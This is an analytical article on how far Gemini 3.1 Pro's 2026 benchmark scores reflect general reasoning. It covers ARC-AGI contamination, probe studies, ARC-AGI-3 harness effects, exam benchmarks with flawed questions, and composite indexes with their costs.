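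*h1* (2026), a later paper on writing computer-checked proofs, found a similar trade-off in mathematics when it put general models in a simple loop and raised their spending limits. To match a specialised prover that solved 66 of 100 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol needed a cap below $9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed one of $25. Spending more can make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage, but on another set of problems 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113 each, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 each.

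In February 2026, Imbue tried the same approach on the puzzles by putting 3.1 Pro in a harness that evolves candidate solutions over several rounds. This raised the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 88.1% to 95.1%, at $8.71 per task. Without the harness, 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher on the public tasks than ARC Prize measured on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize had matched the two sets for human difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. Differences between Imbue's set-up and ARC Prize's could account for some of the gap, but we would also expect such a gap if Google had trained the model on the public tasks or close copies of them.

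## Experiments on whether the puzzle score reflects general reasoning

A model can score well on ARC-AGI-2 by reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, or by training on so many similar puzzles that few are unfamiliar. Such training is a form of contamination, which occurs when training data includes test tasks or tasks very similar to them. ARC Prize believes contamination has affected both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even though it scores models on unpublished tasks.

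### The contamination argument

Hidden tasks stop a model from simply memorising the answers. The foundation's paper on the next test in the series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that this protection is no longer enough:

1. The public and hidden tasks are very similar, as if the designers had drawn both from one pool.
2. Reasoning models can now solve puzzles that differ somewhat from the ones they trained on. A company could therefore raise its score without ever seeing a hidden task.
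3. A company can manufacture similar puzzles in bulk. It asks a model to write new tasks and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the resulting reasoning, and repeats. Millions of such tasks might leave the model with little to work out during the test.
4. Gemini 3 Deep Think appeared to know ARC. While solving a puzzle for ARC Prize, it wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called the value 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours when it shows the grids to people, but the prompt gave only digits and did not mention ARC or its colours.

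The public and hidden tasks are plausibly similar, but it is hard to measure how similar. ARC-AGI-2's designers matched the sets for human difficulty, but two puzzles can be equally hard without sharing a rule. ARC Prize seems to regard similarity as a problem, because for ARC-AGI-3 it published only 25 of 135 tasks and deliberately made the hidden ones different.

Training on manufactured puzzles helps. NVARC, the team that won ARC Prize's 2025 competition, relied heavily on them and scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a model of only 4 billion parameters, although some of that score came from training the model further during the test. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI said that the training data for an early version of o3 included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The rules allow this, since ARC Prize publishes training tasks for anyone to use. Google has not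 said whether it did anything similar with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The colours are good evidence that Gemini 3 had learned ARC's conventions. A model that assigned ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random would get two particular digits right about once in 90 tries. The task files contain only digits, so the model probably learned the colours from the many papers, programs and web pages about ARC. This doesn't show that the model had seen a hidden task or that Google manufactured training puzzles.

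The evidence also comes from an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, which reached only 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 even with Deep Think, so knowing the format was not enough to reach 77.1%. If contamination explains the later rise, Google must have added something to the training of 3.1 Pro, such as many similar puzzles. There is no direct evidence on whether it did.

ARC Prize believes the familiarity helps models, but *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the foundation can't measure how much it helps or tell whether companies created it intentionally.

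Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches to the puzzles and also could not separate better reasoning from contamination or tuning. They suggest comparing a system's scores on successive versions of the test, because the approaches they reviewed generally did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell less, from 98% on ARC-AGI-1 to 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. However, both versions use the same format, so training on manufactured puzzles could have raised both scores.

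### Testing one rule in five ways

Someone who has worked out the rule of the hole-counting puzzle can do more than fill in one grid. They can explain the rule, spot a wrong answer or make up a new example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can do the same. They showed five models the demonstration pairs from each puzzle and set five exercises, or probes:

- Definition: write a program that carries out the rule. The researchers ran it on the original examples, about 250 stored ones and 50 new ones.
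- Classification: decide whether each of five input-output pairs follows the rule. All five judgements must be right.
- Constrained generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
- Inversion: given an output grid, supply an input that would produce it.

For each puzzle, the researchers had a program that produces the correct output for any input, so they could score every probe automatically. They ran each probe in a new conversation so that a model could not see its earlier answers. Each model got one attempt at each probe and at the standard puzzle, where ARC Prize allows two. To limit the cost, the researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low thinking level, whereas ARC Prize had tested it at high.

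The researchers used the 400 public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1, which are relatively easy and which AI companies have probably trained on. They also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, and published them only with the study in September 2026. These are Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, pooled over two runs:

| Exercise | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | New P-ARC tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard puzzle | 89.1% | 45.0% |
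| Definition | 79.2% | 12.0% |
| Classification | 75.9% | 19.0% |
| Constrained generation | 88.0% | 42.0% |
| Editing | 85.8% | 32.0% |
| Inversion | 88.2% | 50.0% |
| All five probes | 58.2% | 4.0% |
| All five, if the probes were independent | 40.0% | 0.2% |

Gemini passed all five probes on 58.2% of the public tasks, the best result of the five models but 31 points below its score on the standard puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matched Gemini on the standard puzzles, with 87.6%, but passed all five probes on only 37.6% of tasks.

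Part of the drop is arithmetic, because passing five probes is harder than passing one. If success on each probe were independent of success on the others, the expected rate would be

0.792 × 0.759 × 0.880 × 0.858 × 0.882 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

At the other extreme, if Gemini's failures on different probes always fell on the same tasks, it would pass all five probes as often as it passed the hardest one, 75.9% of the time. The actual rate is about halfway between the two extremes. Gemini therefore tends to do well or badly on a puzzle as a whole, as we would expect if it grasped some rules and missed others. But on nearly 18% of tasks, it passed the classification probe and failed at least one other.

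Such failures may be careless slips. A solver that understood every rule but slipped on 5% of probes would pass all five only 77% of the time. Beger and colleagues tested this possibility on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using 20 puzzles where it had already passed every probe. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five probes again, and in 20.2% when given the same probe five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without varying the probes. The five-point difference depends heavily on the constrained generation probe, without which the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. The gap might be larger on puzzles that GPT-5.4 had not already mastered, but these results are weak evidence that varied probes expose a lack of understanding rather than careless slips. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with Gemini.

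They did check whether Gemini's answers were consistent with each other. For puzzles where Gemini had written a program that solved all the original examples, they compared that program with its answers to other probes. On the public tasks, Gemini misjudged 154 of 3,365 candidate pairs (4.6%), and nearly all of those judgements contradicted its own program. It also got 7% of its invented pairs and 9% of its inversions wrong. So Gemini sometimes writes a correct rule and then fails to apply it, but not often on familiar puzzles. On the new puzzles, it got 18 of 100 judgements, 5 of 20 invented pairs and 8 of 20 inversions wrong, though these samples are small.

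Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found a similar inconsistency in formal logic. Models often wrote proofs with faulty steps that they could identify as wrong when shown those steps on their own.

Programming trouble explains few of the definition failures. Only 4 of Gemini's 800 programs for the public tasks failed to load, and across the five models about 84% of failed programs produced at least one wrong grid. But some of the programs counted as wrong may express a reasonable alternative rule. In one public task, each row of a 3-by-3 grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the row's new colour. The examples don't show what should happen in a wider grid, so solvers could reasonably disagree. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by using test examples that closely resemble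 the demonstrations, but they acknowledge that some pairs they counted as invalid may fit another rule.

The results on the new puzzles are more damaging. Gemini solved 45.0% of the standard puzzles, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 55%, and passed all five probes in 4 of 100 attempts. Its classification score of 19.0% is barely above the 16.0% that a model would get by calling every pair invalid. It accepted 60% of the wrong answers that people had made and rejected 23% of the valid pairs. The other models passed all five probes on 1% to 8% of tasks.

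Beger and colleagues estimate that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. Gemini did much better on both of those tests, so we would expect it to solve far more than 45.0% of the new puzzles. Contamination would explain the shortfall, since Gemini can't have trained on P-ARC. But there are other explanations:

- Gemini had less time to think. Claude's results suggest that this matters, because its success rate on all five probes of the public tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when the researchers removed its reasoning allowance. On P-ARC, Claude used about twice as many tokens as Gemini and solved 64.0% of the standard puzzles.
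- It had only one attempt, which costs points whenever the examples fit more than one rule.
- P-ARC may be harder than the researchers think. They kept a task if at least one colleague solved it, usually out of two or three who tried, and they ran no formal study with outside participants.

A run of P-ARC at the high thinking level with two attempts would do a lot to settle this, but nobody seems to have published one. Until then, the 45.0% is a reason to doubt that the 77.1% carries over fully to new puzzles, but not a reliable estimate of how much is lost.

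### Right answers from the wrong rules

A model can also solve a puzzle using a rule that the puzzle's designers never intended. ConceptARC is a set of 480 tasks built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside or above and below. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models for both the finished grid and the rule in words on these tasks. They then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, or was wrong.

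In one task, the solver has to pick out a shape on a patterned background. OpenAI's o3 instead looked for the one colour missing from the first row and the first column, and cropped the grid around it. This rule works on the demonstrations, but it would fail if the shape touched the top edge.

When o3 produced a correct grid, its stated rule was unintended or wrong about 28% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only Google model in the experiment, the rate works out to about 30%. The rate for people was 8%, although the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids. A model's stated rule may also differ from the method it used.

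The study shows that a model can produce a correct grid without using the intended reasoning. Its results are weak evidence of how often Gemini 3.1 Pro takes shortcuts, because that model is newer and much stronger than the models tested. Beger and colleagues note that the original ARC tasks may be harder to solve with shortcuts than ConceptARC's simple ones.

Some shortcuts depended on the digits that stand for colours. Green is 3 and red is 2, so a model can use green being "greater" than red, an ordering that a person looking at coloured squares wouldn't see. One way to test for this is to replace the digits with other symbols and leave the rest of the puzzle unchanged.

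*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this change on a different kind of puzzle, in which the solver completes a matrix of digits. The change had little effect on the scores of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, apart from a small drop on logic problems.

A large drop on ARC puzzles could occur because the model relies on arithmetic, trained heavily on ARC's usual notation, or handles unusual symbols less well. The experiment would still be worth running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which nobody seems to have published a result.

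### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A new format makes earlier practice less useful. ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 with six games in July 2025 and launched it in March 2026, a month after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each task is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. On each turn it sees the grid and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on later, harder levels.

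In ARC-AGI-2, the solver receives all the evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether a model can decide what evidence to gather.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

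Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but as with ARC-AGI-2, that figure is for people as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level.

The scoring rule makes 0.40% hard to interpret. Suppose each of the 55 semi-private games had five levels. A model that matched the human baseline on the first level of three games, and completed nothing else, would score 0.36%. A model that completed only the first level of all 55 games, using five times as many actions as the human baseline, would score 0.27%, despite having learned something about every game. Gemini's result shows that it made very little efficient progress, but it could have understood a little about many games or a lot about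 a few.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Most often, the models failed to turn observations into a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container first and then dip it. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and sometimes completed a level by luck and drew the wrong lesson from it. These look like failures of reasoning. The analysis did not cover Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it would be surprising if that model were free of them.

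### How much the test conditions mattered

ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, with no tools and no special harness. The model's visible replies carried over from one turn to the next, but its private reasoning did not, so it had to choose each move without access to the reasoning behind its earlier ones.

The settings used in a test can make a large difference to a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, from July 2026, described tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between turns and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3% with these settings, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them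 for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to all its API customers.

ARC Prize then adopted two ways of testing. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, it keeps its private reasoning and can use compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
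|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Both columns show the same model, so at low effort the test conditions alone accounted for a difference of about 80 points. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A low score in the Standard harness is therefore poor evidence that a model can't work out the games.

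Gemini 3.1 Pro might still have done poorly with better settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which resembles the set-up in which every model scored below 1% in the spring, so most of that difference probably comes from the models themselves. If better settings had tripled Gemini's score, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still have been 1.2%. The effect could have been much larger or smaller, and ARC Prize's published results for the Provider Adapter cover a much stronger model.

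The most direct evidence about Gemini comes from *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five games. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost identical at 24 and 23.

That result is striking for a model that had scored 0.40%, but the researchers changed more than the display. Their harness let Gemini keep its reasoning between turns. They counted a game as won if any of Gemini's runs succeeded, and they couldn't reproduce every game's logic exactly because some of it was spatial. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones. Battleday and colleagues suggest that visual perception accounts for part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3, but retained reasoning could also explain the result.

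ARC Prize disagrees about perception. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a variant of one game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed with some of the public games in mind. The model could evidently read that grid. But it scored 0.0% in another game both with and without the harness, so perception could still be an obstacle elsewhere.

DiG-bench itself avoids most of these complications. It has 70 original games, all presented in short text, with hidden rules and goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its reasoning between turns and faced no penalty for extra steps within a level's limit. It won 18 of the 70 games, while Claude Opus 5, a newer model, won 50. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt, although these players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, and some games took them more than an hour. The researchers chose games that would challenge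 the best models, so 18 out of 70 is not a general success rate.

When Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and goal, without strategy advice, it won 69 of the 70. Its main weakness was therefore in finding out the rules by experiment, rather than in planning or following rules. ARC-AGI-2 does not test this kind of experimentation because each puzzle comes with its examples.

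## Exam questions in science, images and long documents

If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons better in general than Gemini 3 Pro, the gains should also appear on tests that have nothing to do with coloured grids. Google's launch table includes several exam-style benchmarks, which are sets of separate questions with known answers. Epoch AI describes the classic kind as text-only, short, easy to grade, and still easier for human experts than for models. These are the exam rows of Google's table, with two rows on long documents:

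| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 44.4% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code | 51.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 49.0% | 45.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 80.5% | 81.0% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | 84.9% | 77.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
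| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | 26.3% | 26.3% | "Not supported" | "Not supported" | "Not supported" |

These scores date from February 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so none of the scores is a current record.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about 14% of the questions include an image. Roughly a quarter are multiple choice. For the rest, the model must give an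 exact answer, which a second model compares with the answer key.

To make the exam hard for AI, the organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 questions passed, and expert reviewers then chose the final set. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools, 4.4 points ahead of Opus 4.6. With 2,500 questions, that lead is about three standard errors by the simple method used for the puzzles, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) also ranked the model first on this exam, based on the firm's own tests.

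Gemini's lead disappears when models can search the web and run code. Opus 4.6 then scored 53.1% and Gemini 51.4%, although two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. Tools added 13 points to Opus's score and only 7 to Gemini's, which fits the complaint that Google's models used tools less efficiently. But the companies may not have used the same search tools. The exam's answers are also public, so models can find them by searching. In its own tests, Google blocked websites that might contain the answers, such as Hugging Face, but other companies may have blocked more or fewer sites.

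A score on this exam therefore means little without the test conditions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* attributes confusion about the record score to leaderboards that exclude tools or mix results from the full exam with results from its text-only part.

The exam also contains many faulty questions, and the filter probably made this worse. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

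In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam for the Chinese company Alibaba. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. One corrected question was about a method in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. Test-takers had to say how often the second model would accept a token if both were the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because of tiny rounding differences between computer operations, but the theoretical rate is exactly 1.

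Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. The score changes that Zhai and colleagues reported imply that about 650 questions, a quarter of the exam, needed a change to the question or the answer. These are the results for three of the models they tested:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
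| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 33.4% | 43.3% |

The order stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five. Zhai and colleagues did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it would probably gain several points too. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the researchers used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions. That could have biased the corrected key towards answers that models tend to give.

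The exam's organisers say that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do independent research.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its writers wanted questions that a web search would not answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

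The experts' 65% comes from the full set of questions, though some leaderboards compare it with models' scores on Diamond. LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 81.3% for experts on Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above both figures.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 94.3% looks sound. Vals AI, an outside evaluator, reported 95.45% at the high thinking level in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (02/26)* (2026), or 189 correct answers on the 198-question test. The model's lead over others is much less certain. Its 94.3% is about 187 correct answers, and GPT-5.2's 92.4% is about 183. Each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so a four-question difference could easily be luck.

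A reply limit that is too low can still make a model's score misleadingly low. *The Metanym Game* (2026) first limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 82 of the 198 questions right. It ran out of tokens before giving a readable answer to 103 questions, and it got 86% of the rest right. The researchers then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeated the 103 questions, which left 13 without an answer.

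Faulty questions may also prevent any model from reaching 100%. LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score

0.92 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.94, or 94%

That is almost exactly Gemini's score, but 94% is not a firm ceiling. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Fewer questions may be invalid than Epoch estimated, or models may sometimes guess the intended answer to a flawed question. They may also have seen some of the published answers in training. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspect questions, which found independent evidence of a wrong answer in one, ambiguity in another, and a repeated wrong option in the third. Only the first two flaws would be likely to make a strong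 model lose a point.

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models, whatever its exact ceiling. GPT-6 Astra beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by only about four questions on this test, yet it was far ahead on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because of saturation. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* still ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first on 1 September 2026, a quarter of a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that lead is very weak evidence of which model is better at science.

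### CritPt and unpublished physics

Models have far more room to improve on CritPt, a set of unpublished, research-level physics problems that Artificial Analysis runs as part of a wider index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18%, about twice Gemini 3 Pro's score and more than five points ahead of the next-best model.

The physics result is the best evidence from the exams that Google improved more than puzzle-solving. The answers were unpublished, so the model can't have memorised them, and practice on coloured-grid puzzles would hardly help with physics. Even if Google trained the model on many other physics problems, that training would have taught it to solve new ones. The model still failed more than four-fifths of the test, so it was far from dependable at research physics.

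### Images

MMMU-Pro tests whether a model can answer college-level questions about images such as charts and diagrams. Google averages the scores from two versions of the test. One offers ten answer choices, and the other puts the question inside the image.

Google's table puts Gemini 3.1 Pro half a point below Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and ranked 3.1 Pro first, ahead of 3 Pro. Another run or a different mix of the test's two versions could reverse a half-point gap, so these results don't seriously conflict. Both testers put Google's models ahead of their rivals. Neither result is good evidence that the update changed how well Gemini understands images.

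Small differences in score are especially hard to interpret on tests like this because many of the questions are too easy. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks, and on nearly half of the questions the models' average accuracy was above 90%. The ranking of strong models therefore depends mostly on the remaining questions, some of which are hard only because they are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

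### Long documents and the context window

MRCR v2 tests whether a model can find the right passage in a very long conversation. In the version in Google's table, the conversation contains eight very similar requests, for example for poems on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third.

At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9%, up from 77.0% for 3 Pro. This brought Google level with its rivals, which scored between 83.8% and 84.9%. At 1 million tokens, both Gemini models scored 26.3%.

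The two rows use different measures, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) explains for a smaller model. The first is a cumulative score that includes shorter conversations, while the second covers only the full length. This makes the fall from 84.9% to 26.3% look somewhat steeper than it would on a single measure, though 26.3% is still a poor score.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* gives the context window as 1,048,576 tokens, but a model can accept much more text than it uses reliably. Users can expect better results than with Gemini 3 Pro when they give it one long book, but if they fill the window with several years of similar contracts and ask about one clause, they should split up the material or check the answer against the original. A single distinctive fact is easier to find than one of eight near-copies, so the score doesn't mean that the model overlooks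 three-quarters of every long document. Google's table has no results between the two lengths, so we can't tell where performance starts to fall.

### How to read Google's comparison table

Google's table combines results from several testers. Google published nearly identical methods for Deep Think in February and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March, so the 3.1 Pro table probably follows them too. Google gives its own models one attempt at each question and averages several runs on small benchmarks. For rival models, it generally uses the developers' own scores, as it seems to have done for GPT-5.2.

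Even the scores in the two Gemini columns may come from different testers. In the Deep Think comparison, Google took Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam from Scale AI's leaderboard and calculated the newer system's score itself. If it did the same for 3.1 Pro, part of the rise from 37.5% to 44.4% could reflect a difference in testing. Zhai and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions, and using that score as the baseline would reduce the gain from seven points to four.

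Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on GPQA Diamond when Epoch AI tested it, compared with the 86.4% that Google had reported. The difference was well within the margin of error, so the scores that companies report for their own models aren't necessarily inflated.

Google shows rivals' results at their top thinking levels, or uses the best available result if a company published none at that setting. The table doesn't list the cost of the extra reasoning.

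A dash in the table means that Google gave no score. GPT-5.3-Codex has dashes in every exam row, so the table doesn't show how it compares with the other models on those exams. The last MRCR row lists Opus 4.6 as "not supported", but in its launch announcement for that model, Anthropic offered a 1-million-token context window in beta and reported 76% on the eight-request test at that length. Google may have counted only generally available features, but its table leaves out a result nearly 50 points higher than Gemini's.

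Google did publish other results in which Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed. In its table, Opus 4.6 leads on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and rivals lead in several rows on coding and office work. Mowshowitz credited Google for this in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

Google also left out calibration error, the second measure that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam report. They ask models to state their confidence in each answer, and the error is high when a model is often confident and wrong. Scale AI ranks models by accuracy but stresses this measure as well. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on the original exam, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but had a calibration error of 56, compared with 45 for GPT-5.2 and 40 for Opus 4.6.

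## Composite indexes from independent evaluators

A composite index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis's index ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first in February 2026, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, while Epoch AI's index has it level with Opus 4.6 and a point behind GPT-5.2.

### How Artificial Analysis built its index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Version 4.0, which the firm used from January to June 2026, had ten tests in four equally weighted categories. The last column shows where Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in February.

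| Category | Test | What the model does | Gemini first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produces documents, spreadsheets and other office work | No |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Handles simulated customer support | No |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Completes tasks in a terminal | Yes |
| Coding | SciCode | Writes code for scientific problems | Yes |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-level questions | Yes |
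| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | Yes |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solves unpublished physics problems | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts, or declines to answer | Yes |
| General | AA-LCR | Reasons over long documents | No |
| General | IFBench | Follows precise instructions | No |

According to VentureBeat, AA-Omniscience made up 12.5% of the index. The six tests Gemini led therefore covered two whole categories and half of another, or 62.5% of the index by weight. Gemini did not lead either agent test.

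Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself, whereas Google's launch table combines scores from different testers. It gives every model the same prompts and uses the developer's recommended temperature where there is one, which avoids testing Gemini at too low a setting.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 53, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at 51, and GLM-5 at 50. Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% margin of less than one point either way, based on more than ten repeated runs of certain models, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain Gemini's four-point lead. That margin doesn't account for which questions were chosen, though, and some of the tests are small. Terminal-Bench Hard has only 44 tasks, so Gemini's 54% on it has a standard error of about 7.5 points if we treat the tasks as a sample, as we did with the ARC puzzles.

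Google DeepMind gave Artificial Analysis access to the model before its release, as it had done with Gemini 3 Pro. Early access lets an evaluator publish on launch day, but it also gives the developer some influence, because the developer chooses who gets it. There is no evidence that this affected the scores.

An earlier Gemini model compared the answers in GDPval-AA, and another graded AA-Omniscience. The GDPval-AA grader could have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro when judging office work, but the model still finished behind four rivals on that test. AA-Omniscience leaves less room for bias because the grader mostly checks a short answer against a reference.

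### What the test run cost

Artificial Analysis also reports the cost of running the whole index at each developer's public prices. This is more informative than the price per token, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them.

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 53 | $2,486 |
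| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 51 | $2,304 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 |

Gemini produced about 57 million output tokens, including its reasoning, at $12 per million:

57 × $12 = $684

The remaining $208 was spent mostly on input tokens. At $2 per million, it would buy about 104 million of them, nearly twice the number of output tokens. That is plausible because an agent typically sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step.

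GPT-5.2's run cost about 2.6 times as much as Gemini's, mainly because it used more tokens. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* put GPT-5.2's total at 130 million tokens, or 2.3 times Gemini's. Gemini's total cost, including input, works out to $15.65 per million output tokens. At that rate, GPT-5.2's run would have cost about $2,030. The extra tokens account for roughly four-fifths of the $1,412 difference, and the rest comes from higher prices or more input per token of output.

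Opus 4.6 also used more tokens than Gemini, at a higher price per token. GLM-5 was the cheapest of the four. It cost 39% less than Gemini and scored seven points lower.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 48 on the same version of the index in January. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nine points higher while using only about 2% more output tokens, which is further evidence that longer reasoning doesn't explain most of the improvement. It is also evidence against VentureBeat's impression that the new "high" setting behaves like a small Deep Think, at least on these ten tests.

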